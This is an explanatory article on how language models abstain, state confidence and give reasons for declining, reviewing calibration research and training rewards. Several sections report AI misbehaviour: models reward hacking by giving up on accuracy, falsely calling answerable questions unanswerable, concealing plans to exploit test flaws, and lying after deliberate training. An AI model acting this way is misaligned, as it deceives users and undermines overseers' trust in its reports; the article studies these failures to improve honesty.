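The researchers also told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it had a 50% chance of abstaining at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma largely ignored the instruction at first, and the researchers tried 20 rewordings to find one that worked well. A developer who writes a threshold into the prompt therefore has only rough control over when the model abstains. It is safer to get a confidence number from the model and have ordinary software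 compare it with the threshold.

The confidence that models stated in the second pass predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities, which were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Low stated confidence is therefore better evidence that a model will decline than that its answer would be wrong. If a model declines and also reports low confidence, an auditor shouldn't count these as two independent signs of an error, since the same self-assessment may have produced both.

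### Who sets the threshold

A bare "I don't know" applies the same confidence threshold to every user. For example, GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right without the option to abstain. With the option, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, the option to abstain raises the average score from −0.45 to −0.10. If an error loses only 1 point, the option lowers the score from 0.27 to 0.17. Users with the smaller penalty lose many correct answers to caution that only users with the larger penalty need, and they can't recover those answers from an "I don't know".

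A reported probability leaves that decision to the user. If the labetalol answer comes with a well-calibrated probability of 0.7, a pharmacology student who will check it against a textbook might set her threshold at 0.5 and accept it. Hospital software with a threshold of 0.9 would send the same answer to a pharmacist.

Labels can also set the threshold in advance, even when the answer stays visible. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) trains models to follow each answer with "sure" or "unsure", and counts "unsure" as an abstention. The training rewards "sure" if at least five of ten sampled answers agree with the one given, and "unsure" otherwise. The hospital can't use this label to apply its threshold of 0.9, because an answer with five samples in agreement and an answer with ten should both get "sure". A number could distinguish them,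 and a developer can train a model to report one for many users at once by averaging the reward over many thresholds.

Showing a confidence score is useful only if people take it into account. Software will reject every answer below its threshold, but a patient may read "500 mg" beside a confidence of 0.3 and take 500 mg. Kalai and colleagues suggest that withholding such answers may be better in many applications, particularly from people who disregard low-confidence warnings.

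The threshold rule can quantify this risk. When an error loses 3 points, using an answer with a 0.3 chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. If only one reader in five uses the answer despite the warning, showing it averages −0.36 points per reader, while withholding it scores zero. For a question about a film director, an error might lose only 0.25 points, and using an answer with the same chance of being right would gain 0.125 points on average.

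A designer can hide answers below a minimum confidence from patients but still show them to pharmacists and programs, which can apply their own thresholds. Because the minimum applies to every patient, the designer should base it on the harm that a wrong dose could do. A reason code shown in place of a hidden answer will help the patient only if it gives the real reason the answer was hidden.

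## Whether the reasons a model gives for declining are true

A wrong reason code can mislead someone as badly as a wrong answer. Suppose the chatbot withholds its labetalol answer because its confidence is too low, but returns the code `patient_details_missing`. The woman asking for her father adds his age and asthma history, asks again and still gets no answer. If the first code had been true, she would have called a pharmacist instead of asking again.

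### Six reasons for declining

A model may decline for at least six reasons, and each calls for a different next step. The codes below are invented for illustration.

| Reason code | Example | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| `model_does_not_know` | What is the starting dose of a drug that regulators approved last week? | Check a reference book, or use a system that can search |
| `question_ambiguous` | How much labetalol should he take? | Say who "he" is, with his age and medical history |
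| `premise_false` | Why do adults start labetalol at 500 mg twice a day? | Find out where the 500 mg came from and correct the question |
| `not_in_documents` | What is the British dose for elderly patients? (The chatbot has only the American label.) | Supply the British document |
| `nobody_knows` | How many people will take labetalol in 2050? | Ask for an estimate with a range, or stop looking |
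| `rule_forbids` | What dose should I take? (The company bars dosing advice.) | Ask a pharmacist |

The codes are claims about different things, so they have to be checked in different ways. Software can check `not_in_documents` by searching the documents, and `rule_forbids` by looking at the company's rules. A tester can check `model_does_not_know` by making the model answer anyway and counting how often it is right. But `premise_false` and `nobody_knows` are claims about the world, and a model can get them wrong like any other answer. A model also has to know more to use either of them correctly than to admit that it doesn't know.

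In *PassiveQA*, Baidya (2026) distinguishes ambiguous questions, where the user could supply what is missing and the system should ask for it, from missing facts, where nothing the user says would help and the system should abstain. For example, someone asks a legal chatbot about redundancy pay, and it finds the right law and says that employees qualify after two years, without learning that this person has worked for only fourteen months. A confidence score can't show whether to ask or abstain, because it might be 0.3 in both cases. The three systems Baidya tested, which search documents before answering, abstained in fewer than 14% of the cases that called for it.

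### What refusal fields record

Current programming interfaces cover only the last row of the table. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists six values besides `refusal` for the `stop_reason` field, including `end_turn`, for a reply the model finished normally, and `max_tokens`, for one that reached its length limit. None of the six means that the model didn't know the answer. A reply of "I don't know the dose" should therefore come with `end_turn`, the same value as a correct answer.

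After a refusal, a second field called `stop_details` contains the policy category behind it and an explanation. Anthropic tells developers that they can usually get a response by sending the refused request to another of its models, but that they should change the prompt if the category is `reasoning_extraction`.

Safety classifiers, programs that screen text for policy violations, set the `refusal` value. The value therefore records what a classifier did, and its truth doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. It is true even if the classifier misjudged a harmless question, because the classifier did stop the reply.

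OpenAI's current guide still describes the refusals marked by its `refusal` field as safety-based. Some refusals may never reach the field. In *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user of version 1.57.0 of the Python library describes prompts that the model declined while the field stayed empty. The model wrote "I'm sorry" when the developer's format had room for text, but it couldn't when the format allowed only a whole number. In one such response, it gave a word count of 0, which a program would take for a real count. The thread contains only a few users' reports, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since.

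### Denying that something exists

A model that doesn't know a fact may claim that the fact doesn't exist. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measures how often this happens, using a test built from the wiki of *Minecraft*, a video game that keeps gaining new items. The models could search the wiki only as it stood on 31 March 2025. The test has 300 questions about things that appear only on later pages, and 700 that the older pages answer.

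One question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context didn't contain the answer and that it would need to know whether copper horse armour exists. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not "a recognized item in the game", put its protection at 0 points and offered the figure for golden armour instead. Llama 3.3 70B, without access to the pages, made up a figure of 8.

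Gemma's reason amounts to `not_in_documents`, which is true, and the player can check the current wiki. Qwen's amounts to `premise_false`, and a player who believes it may give up. Someone with the armour on screen would spot the mistake, but Thakur and colleagues point out that a software agent using the reply might not. The same mistake about a newly approved drug could lead hospital software to treat the name on a prescription as a typo.

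A model needs a complete and current list of items to support a claim that one doesn't exist, but it can report ignorance just by detecting that it has no information about that item. Thakur and colleagues therefore count a denial as unsupported even when it is correct. They tested 27 models, 13 of them with reasoning both on and off, and had a language model classify the replies. Its labels matched the majority view of three people on 96% of a sample of 70.

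| Replies to questions about newer items | Admits not knowing | Denies the premise |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.1% | 32.4% |
| One search | 56.4% | 13.8% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 17.5% |

Most of the remaining replies gave an answer. Searching once helped a lot, but allowing more searches undid some of the benefit and raised accuracy on the answerable questions only from 68.5% to 69.3%. After one search, for example, GPT-OSS 120B declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. When it could search again, it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

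Reasoning made false denials more common. Without search, turning reasoning on significantly lowered the share of honest admissions for eight of the 13 models and raised it for none. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the share fell from 49.0% to 11.4%. Most of the lost admissions became denials, and the result changed when Thakur and colleagues counted denials as abstentions too. Reasoning therefore seems to have changed the reasons models gave for declining as well as their willingness to decline. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training makes models abstain less, but that effect depends partly on what a tester counts as abstaining.

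The test covers a single game and none of the largest commercial models. The prompt also included no warning that the game might contain newer items. A developer could add the date of the documents to the prompt, though Thakur and colleagues haven't tested whether that would reduce denials.

### Blaming the question

A model may also call a question unanswerable when it has only failed to find the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 1,000 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each puzzle lists some facts and a conclusion that those facts prove true or false.

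When the models had to choose between "True" and "False", they got 79% of the puzzles right on average. With "Unknown" as a third option, they chose it for 34.5% of the puzzles, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Ling and colleagues then returned to the puzzles that the models had marked "Unknown" and did two things:

- They removed the "Unknown" option and made the model choose again. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would get 50%.
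- In a separate run, they asked the model why it had chosen "Unknown". It could say that the puzzle was too difficult and it had given up, or that the question was objectively unanswerable because the information was insufficient. Depending on the model and the set of puzzles, the models gave the second reason for 94.6% to 100% of these puzzles.

That reason was false every time, because every puzzle had an answer. If a system had reported it as a reason code, users would have looked for more facts when they needed only more careful work or a better model.

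Ling and colleagues go further and conclude that the models could answer these puzzles but denied it. The evidence for this is weaker. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the puzzles and guesses the rest, it will get *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 of them right. Setting this equal to 0.66 gives *k* = 0.32, so even on the paper's own estimate the models knew only about a third of the answers. A model that leaned slightly towards the right answer on every puzzle would also score 66% without knowing any of the answers. GPT-5.4-nano got 52.5% right on the harder set, which is no better than chance.

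The models also had help on the second attempt. The follow-up message told them to pay more attention and said the answer could be reasoned out, which contradicted what they had claimed. The original run without an "Unknown" option had no such message, so it gives a fairer comparison. With the option added, the models marked 34.5% of the puzzles "Unknown" and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. If they did equally well on the other puzzles in both runs, then without the option they had answered about 57% of the puzzles marked "Unknown" correctly, not much better than guessing.

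It is also unclear whether the models misreported their own thinking. The instructions for the harder set were to judge whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined given the facts", so "Unknown" meant that the facts didn't settle it. A model that overlooked a proof would wrongly judge the facts to be insufficient, and "unanswerable" would then accurately report that judgment. Neither of the two available reasons let a model say that it thought the facts were insufficient but might have missed something.

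One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. Its premises include the following:

- Jack is either an employee or a wage earner.
- All employees are wage earners, and all wage earners are human.
- Jack is either a human or a phone.
- All iPhones are cell phones, and all cell phones are phones.

The conclusion to test is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. It is false, because the premises imply that Jack is human and therefore not a phone. GPT-5.4-nano's reasoning showed that the premises don't make Jack an iPhone, but not that they rule it out. Ling and colleagues say that this reasoning matches the correct answer, but showing that a claim doesn't follow is different from showing that it is false.

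They also used a program to extract a conclusion from the reasoning trace behind each "Unknown". It classified 40.6% of the traces as pointing to the right answer and 37.4% as pointing to the opposite one, a difference that could be due to chance. The traces therefore don't show that the models had worked out the answers and then withheld them.

In another variation, Ling and colleagues replaced the word "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and the models chose these words almost as often. They take this as evidence that the extra option itself triggers abstention, whatever its label means. But the instructions still mentioned "undetermined", and the replacement word was the only option that could express it. One model chose "Cerulean" and explained that it was a "placeholder for uncertainty".

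An "Unknown" is still some evidence that a puzzle has no answer. On 600 other puzzles whose facts didn't settle the conclusion, the models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time. If half of all questions were unanswerable, about 71% of the "Unknown" replies would be true. If only one in ten were, about 22% would be. A developer therefore can't tell how reliable a code like "Unknown" is without knowing what share of users' questions are unanswerable.

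The percentages may not hold for the public versions of these models. Ling and colleagues used a partner company's servers, and they report that the models performed very differently there.

The researchers suspect that training is part of the cause. In the two smaller Gemma models they tested, instruction tuning (training on examples of instructions and good replies) raised both accuracy and the number of mistaken "Unknown" replies. In the two larger models, the accuracy gain remained but the increase in mistaken replies mostly disappeared. They think training doesn't teach the model to distinguish questions that have no answer from questions it merely finds hard, because "Unknown" earns the same reward in both cases.

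### Signals inside the model

If a model's internal activity depends on why it declines, a developer could in principle use that activity to check the stated reason. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for such differences in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They built pairs of requests that differ only in the cause for declining:

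| Cause | Should decline | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (an invented title) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Forbidden by a rule | Write a tutorial on how to pick a lock on a front door. | Write a tutorial on how to draft a weekly meal plan. |

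For each cause, they calculated the average difference in activations between 64 requests that the model should decline and the 64 matching requests that it should answer. They called this difference an abstention direction, and added or subtracted it in the same way that *Causal Evidence* changed Gemma's confidence.

Adding a direction in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B tended to make the model decline more, and subtracting it made the model decline less. When asked "When was the bill introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance?", the model at first confidently answered 1940. With the ambiguity direction added, it asked which bill the user meant.

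The three directions overlap only a little. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.19 between missing knowledge and rules, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and rules. The model therefore seems to represent the three causes partly separately, which is encouraging for checking reason codes this way.

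However, even this small overlap may affect behaviour. Qwen3-4B didn't recall anyone named Susie Trenton, an invented character, when asked who plays her in the film *When We First Met*. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for rules, the model made up an actress. A developer who suppresses excessive refusals in this way might also get more made-up answers.

The experiment didn't test the model's stated reasons. To do that, researchers would have to ask the model why it declined and compare its reply with the direction that best matched its activity. Itai and colleagues also drew their test requests from the same set of paired templates that produced the directions, so the method may work less well on ordinary questions.

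### When a true reason would reveal the secret

If a chatbot declines because of a rule that isn't secret, it should name the rule. A chatbot that isn't allowed to give dosing advice has no need to claim that it doesn't know the dose, and a user who believes that claim may waste time rephrasing the question.

Declining honestly is hard when the true reason would disclose what the rule protects. Suppose someone asks a hospital's chatbot whether a colleague is a patient there, and she is. The specific true reason is that her records are confidential, but saying so reveals that she has records. The chatbot could instead give a vague true reason, "I can't discuss who is a patient here", or a specific false one, "We have no record of that name."

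The vague reason protects her only if the chatbot gives it for every name. If callers usually hear "no record" when they ask about strangers, any other reply implies that the person is a patient. The same problem arises when someone lists five recipes for a poison and asks whether each would work. A chatbot that dismisses four of them and refuses to discuss the fifth has identified the one that works, so it has to decline all five. Declining every question of this kind also withholds harmless answers, such as the fact that another colleague is not a patient.

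The false reason avoids that problem, and the caller suspects nothing. But her brother, trying to find her after an accident, would believe it and search other hospitals. The false reason also makes the chatbot's other replies less useful. If the chatbot says "no record" 1,000 times a month and 20 of those replies are lies, anyone who learns of the practice has to double-check all 1,000. The vague reason is therefore better. It leaves the brother without an answer, but he knows he hasn't had one and can ask elsewhere.

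An auditor may still need the full reason, which the system can keep in a private log. Anthropic's `stop_details` field allows this for refusals because it goes to the developer's program, which can record the category and show the user something less specific. The chatbot can also give the next step without the reason. It can tell every caller, "I can't discuss who is a patient here, but relatives can ask at the main desk with proof of identity," and the brother will know where to go.

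## Training a report separately from the answer

A chatbot writes 0.85 or `patient_details_missing` because its training made that output likely. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to make these reports accurate. A developer who wants accurate reports has to reward them too. That reward must not increase when the chatbot overstates its confidence, and adding it must not make the answers worse.

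### Why squared error rewards honesty

A model gets its best expected Brier score by reporting its true chance of being correct, and the derivation is short. Call the true chance *q* and the reported one *p*. The squared error is (1 − *p*)² for a correct answer and *p*² for a wrong one, so on average it is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Only (*p* − *q*)² depends on the report. If the true probability is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9 and 0.30 for reporting 1. Statisticians call a penalty strictly proper if the true probability is always the single best report.

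Absolute error looks just as reasonable but isn't proper. Its average is

*q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*)

The expected absolute error is a straight line in the reported probability *p*, so training on it would reward the model for exaggerating. The best report is always 1 if the true chance *q* is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below. When *q* is 0.7, the model loses 0.42 on average by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1.

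### From abstention to a confidence number

The same reward follows from the threshold rule, under which a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Multiplying both scores by 1 − *t* doesn't change any decision. A correct answer then earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one earns −*t*, and an abstention still earns 0. If *v* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, any answer earns *v* − *t*.

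The developer doesn't know which threshold each user will choose, so suppose that every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely and that software shows the answer whenever *p* is at least *t*. The average reward is

∫₀^*p* (*v* − *t*) d*t* = *pv* − *p*²/2 = ½[*v* − (*p* − *v*)²]

The last step works because *v*² equals *v*. Rewarding good abstention at every threshold therefore amounts to giving one point for a correct answer, subtracting the squared error of the confidence, and halving the result. A model that maximizes this reward serves both the student with a threshold of 0.5 and the hospital with a threshold of 0.9.

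Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, scale the points differently and get the whole expression instead of half:

| Scaling | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Average over thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule times 1 − *t* | 1 − *t* | 0 | −*t* | ½[*v* − (*p* − *v*)²] |
| Wu and colleagues | 1 | 2*t* − 1 | −1 | *v* − (*p* − *v*)² |

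Each entry in the second row is twice the one above it, plus 2*t* − 1. The 2*t* − 1 term doesn't depend on what the model does and averages zero, so the two scalings reward the same behaviour.

The penalty depends on the assumption about users. Wu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which turns the squared penalty into a logarithmic one that penalizes confident errors much more heavily.

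An earlier, more direct method put a random threshold in each training prompt and rewarded the model for following it, but this failed. The model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, declined to answer about as often whatever the threshold was, and it declined too often even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty. Training the model to write a number and having software compare it with the threshold worked much better.

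They trained on maths problems and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. The calibration error below is a smoothed version of ECE.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 | 0.599 |
| Trained only to be correct | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 | 0.518 |
| Trained on the averaged reward | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 | 0.161 |
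| GPT-5, for comparison | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 | 0.208 |

The small model ended up much better than GPT-5, now an old model, at ranking its own answers, and it lost no accuracy. Wu and colleagues' main measure is a different one. It takes the ratio of right to wrong answers among those shown, averages it over all thresholds, and compares it with the ratio when the model answers everything. On a logarithmic scale, the small model gained 0.802 and GPT-5 gained 0.207, but each gain is relative to that model's own starting point. If the logarithms are natural, the small model reached about 1.5 right answers for each wrong one and GPT-5 about 2.6, so a user would still get fewer errors per correct answer from GPT-5.

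The skill partly carried over to SimpleQA's obscure factual questions, where AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704. Calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451. Wu and colleagues present this as matching much larger models, but both errors are large. The small model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so its average confidence must have been around 0.5.

Wu and colleagues also trained models to rate each step of a solution, using only the final answer as feedback. One version multiplied the step ratings and the other took the lowest. If ten steps each get 0.8, the product is 0.11, a sensible figure for a wrong solution, even though every step looks fairly safe. With the lowest-rating version, the model can reach 0.11 only by giving some step a rating that low. This version was better at telling sound steps from faulty ones, with an AUROC of 0.788 against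 0.741. For the labetalol reply, whose two claims don't build on each other, a developer could just grade each claim.

### One reward for both

RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which several later methods try to improve, also uses the formula *v* − (*p* − *v*)² as its reward. The model writes an answer and a confidence figure, and a single reward strengthens or weakens everything it wrote. CALIBER, which trains an early and a late confidence figure, treats the late one the same way.

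RLCR gives correct and wrong answers the same reward when the model reports zero confidence. A correct answer gets 1 − (0 − 1)² = 0, and a wrong answer gets 0 − (0 − 0)² = 0. Most of these experiments use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question and strengthens those with above-average rewards. If every attempt reports zero confidence, all the rewards are equal, so GRPO doesn't strengthen the correct attempts.

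The incentive to improve on hard questions is weak even when the reports are honest. When *p* = *q*, the average reward is *q*², so raising the chance of being right from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Under a plain reward for correctness, both improvements would add 0.1.

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and tested each on three sets of questions. RLCR lowered accuracy in eight of the nine cases, compared with training for correctness alone. For Qwen2.5-3B on one set, accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%, while ECE improved from 0.528 to 0.091.

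Some of that improvement may be worthless. On a verified version of SimpleQA, the same model answered only 21.2% of questions correctly, but its reports separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.983). Its Brier score and ECE were both 0.027, as happens when nearly every report is close to 0 or 1. A model could get these scores by making no effort to answer correctly and then correctly reporting that its answers are wrong. Xuan and colleagues call the loss of accuracy reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to score well without doing the task.

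One remedy multiplies the squared error by 1/3. The other, the margin-separated calibration reward (MSCR), gives a reward of 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − *p*)²] for a correct answer and −β₂*p*² for a wrong one, so correct answers earn at least 1 and wrong answers earn at most 0.

| Reward | Correct, *p* = 0 | Correct, *p* = 1 | Wrong, *p* = 0 | Wrong, *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Squared error times 1/3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | −0.33 |
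| MSCR with β₁ = β₂ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

MSCR raised accuracy in six of the nine cases and lowered it by at most 0.7 percentage points in the other three, but it lost much of the calibration. In the case where RLCR had halved accuracy, MSCR reached 45.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.303.

Xuan and colleagues credit the strict gap between correct and wrong answers, but the smaller weight on squared error also creates a gap. The MSCR row in the table is exactly 1.5 times the row above it, as it would be at any value of *p*. Whenever β₁ equals β₂, MSCR just rescales the weighted reward. If they differ, the true probability is no longer the best report. With β₁ twice β₂, for example, a model with an even chance of being right scores best by reporting 0.67.

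Wu and colleagues used the same formula as RLCR without losing accuracy. They trained on maths instead of search, and they used a different algorithm, PPO, which doesn't compare each attempt only with other attempts at the same question. Either difference could explain why their model avoided the trap at zero, but no experiment has tested the two separately.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the number

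Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the shared reward is itself the problem. Their proof treats confidence as a property of the whole response and assumes that correct responses tend to be more confident. Training an overconfident model to favor correct responses then raises its confidence further, while training it to be less confident makes correct responses less likely. If the model instead writes its confidence as a number after the answer, it can learn to change the number without changing the answer.

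Their method, DCPO, splits each response at a marker. The reasoning and answer earn *v*. The number earns −|*p* − *T*|, where the target is

*T* = ½*s* + ½*v*

and *s* is the share of eight attempts at the question that were correct. If six of the eight are right, the target is 0.875 for a correct attempt and 0.375 for a wrong one. Each reward adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens in its own part.

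Using absolute error is a flaw because the best report is then the median of the possible targets, not their average. Suppose the model gets a question right 70% of the time and can't tell which attempts are correct. With eight attempts, the target averages 0.7 but its median is about 0.81, so reporting 0.81 earns the most reward on average. On a question the model gets right 30% of the time, the best report is about 0.19. Ma and colleagues prove that the best average report equals the true success rate, but the proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, which their reward isn't. Squaring the error would fix this, because the best report would then be the average target.

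DCPO did well in its own paper's tests despite the flaw. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, it averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 across five sets of maths problems. RLCR had nearly the same calibration error, 0.139, but only 56.5% accuracy. Removing the separation from DCPO lowered its accuracy to 57.3% and raised its ECE to 0.258, so splitting the reward helped in that setting.

A later comparison supports only half of this. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model three times with each method and tested it on seven sets of maths problems. DCPO was again more accurate than RLCR, at 72.2% against 68.2%. But its ECE was 0.217, worse than RLCR's 0.159 and no better than the 0.199 of a model trained only to be correct. A reward that favours exaggeration could cause this poor calibration, but nobody has tested whether it did.

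### Why written numbers bunch together

All these methods have the model write its confidence as text, and models use very few distinct values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examines three open models before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of their responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and confidence clustered at high values for wrong answers too.

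Reinforcement learning has trouble correcting this because it can reward only the numbers that the model happens to write. The pressure to write a given number more often equals

(probability of writing it) × (its average reward − the average reward of everything the model writes)

Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, and the model reports 0.9 in 99 attempts out of 100 and 0.3 in the other. The honest report of 0.3 gets a much higher reward, but training pushes the model towards it about 25 times more weakly than if the model reported the two numbers equally often.

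Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its calibration error but did not improve its AUROC. The confidence values it gave most often moved closer to its average accuracy, but it did not learn which answers deserved lower confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier set, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

CalibSFT, a proposed preliminary stage, trains the model on its own responses after software has replaced the confidence in each one with a better figure. These figures are spread evenly across the scale, since 61% of them would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns the confidence figures from all the responses but the reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to repeat its mistakes. Adding this stage improved calibration for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, including RLCR and DCPO, while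 accuracy stayed similar.

### Reading confidence from two tokens

Fan and colleagues avoid written numbers. They define a confidence channel by two choices: how the system turns what the model has written so far into a number, and how the calibration penalty reaches that number. In RLCR and DCPO, the model writes a number by random sampling, and the penalty affects it only through the reward. Changing the reward formula changes neither choice.

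Their method, CREDO, adds two reserved tokens to the model's vocabulary, *H* for high and *L* for low. After the answer, the model writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with it. The system then reads the probabilities of the two tokens at the next position and calculates

*c* = P(*H*) / [P(*H*) + P(*L*)]

If *H* has a probability of 0.68 and *L* has 0.12, the confidence is 0.85. This confidence doesn't depend on which token the model then writes, and it can take any value between 0 and 1.

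Training can also be more direct, because *c* changes smoothly with the model's weights, whereas a written numeral either appears or doesn't. The training program can therefore calculate exactly how to adjust each weight to reduce the squared error (*c* − *T*)², as in ordinary regression. The target *T* mixes the attempt's result with the group's average, as in DCPO.

Squaring the error removes the exaggeration, but the mixed target still pulls reports towards the model's average accuracy on the question. Suppose the model gets a question right 70% of the time and correctly estimates that one attempt has a 0.9 chance of being right. With the paper's settings, the best report for that attempt is 0.81. For an attempt with a 0.2 chance, the best report is 0.42.

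Fan and colleagues report these results on maths problems for one training run of each method:

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to be correct | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 | 0.179 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 | 0.181 |
| DCPO | 71.5% | 0.222 | 0.846 | 0.195 |
| Trained only to be correct, with an added predictor | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 | 0.111 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 | 0.088 |

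On programming problems, CREDO had an accuracy of 61.4% and an ECE of 0.052 in the same run. The best averages among the other three methods were 58.1% and 0.075.

CREDO also produced many more distinct confidence levels, which allows a finer choice of cut-off. On the programming problems it produced 932, compared with 10 for DCPO and 12 for RLCR. DCPO gave its highest confidence level to about half of all answers, so a user who wanted only the safest quarter couldn't have picked them out.

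The model has information that the bunched numbers don't show. For the other methods, the team replaced the written numeral with an average of all the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. For the model trained only to be correct, this raised the AUROC on maths from 0.775 to 0.864 over three runs, while the ECE barely changed, from 0.199 to 0.192. Averaging improved the ranking of answers, but only training on the number brought it close to the true success rate.

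The fourth row of the table is the most useful for a developer who wants real separation between the report and the answer. The team trained the model only to be correct, and added a small predictor that learned to judge each answer without influencing how the model learned to answer. This setup achieved most of CREDO's calibration improvement on maths but less of it on programming, where its ECE was 0.125.

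CREDO does better partly because it keeps the answer and the confidence report less separate. When it trains the answers, it gives extra weight to attempts whose result was far from the reported confidence, such as a wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence. Without this step, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.1% on maths and from 61.4% to 57.2% on programming. Removing the written analysis of possible errors also lowered accuracy, but calibration on maths stayed about the same.

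### An output that never gains from hiding things

A confidence number tells the reader how likely the answer is to be right, but a report can also describe what the model did. For example, the labetalol chatbot might cite the British prescribing document without having opened it. If a grader rewards answers that look well sourced, training will make the chatbot more likely to cite documents it hasn't opened, and may also make it more likely to deny this when asked.

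Some researchers hope to avoid this by reserving one part of the output for honest reports and never rewarding concealment there. The idea comes partly from reasoning traces, where models sometimes write openly that they will exploit a flaw in a test, then leave this out of the reply. They are probably open in the trace because training never rewarded them for hiding the plan there. In a reserved block, a model might be just as open, drawing on everything it knows without its habits of concealment.

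A team at Anthropic tested both this idea and a simpler one, which was to train the model to report honestly on its own deceptive behaviour in ordinary replies. The simpler method raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five kinds of test that the training had not included, which still left about half the answers dishonest. In three of the five, the researchers had deliberately trained the model to lie about a particular subject, and honesty training on unrelated subjects made it lie less about that one too.

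For the reserved block, the team trained the model to put honest reports inside a special tag and tried several ways to set the tag apart. In one version, the model wrote there in a style quite unlike its usual replies. In another, they trained it to lie in its ordinary replies to the same questions it had to answer truthfully in the block. None of the versions did better than making the model more honest in general and then asking it to use the tag, with no training on the tag. Although the team had only trained the model to be honest in the block, it lied there about the same things they had trained or prompted it to lie about in its ordinary replies.

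Honesty training also seems to work only where the model would otherwise have lied. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to lie in half of its first replies but always tell the truth when asked about them afterwards. In a variant that the original paper left out, they trained only the truthful follow-ups. The model already answered the follow-ups truthfully every time, and the extra training had almost no effect on later tests. Rewarding a chatbot for correctly reporting that labetalol is a beta-blocker would have equally little effect, since it has no tendency to deny it.

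The same point makes OpenAI's work on confessions hard to interpret. In that work, a model writes a separate account of its own misbehaviour, and a language model grades the account. Training improved the confessions slightly, but the model already confessed fairly often before this training and didn't appear to leave things out on purpose. The training may therefore have made the confessions more thorough rather than more honest.

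### Shared weights and blind graders

The case for separate rewards depends on the model learning separate tendencies for answering and reporting. DCPO's mask controls which tokens a reward acts on, but the same weights produce both parts of the response. A weight update that makes "0.3" more likely after a doubtful answer also slightly changes how the model writes its next answer. Ma and colleagues' proof leaves out this effect by assuming that the two parts are learned independently.

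The experiments suggest that training the report and training the answer affect each other. In CREDO, training the written analysis of errors changed how often the answers were right. In Anthropic's tests, the team trained dishonesty into ordinary replies, and it also appeared in the block. Separation may still be possible, since reasoning traces seem to differ from replies in what they disclose. But a developer has to demonstrate the separation and can't infer it from the reward formula.

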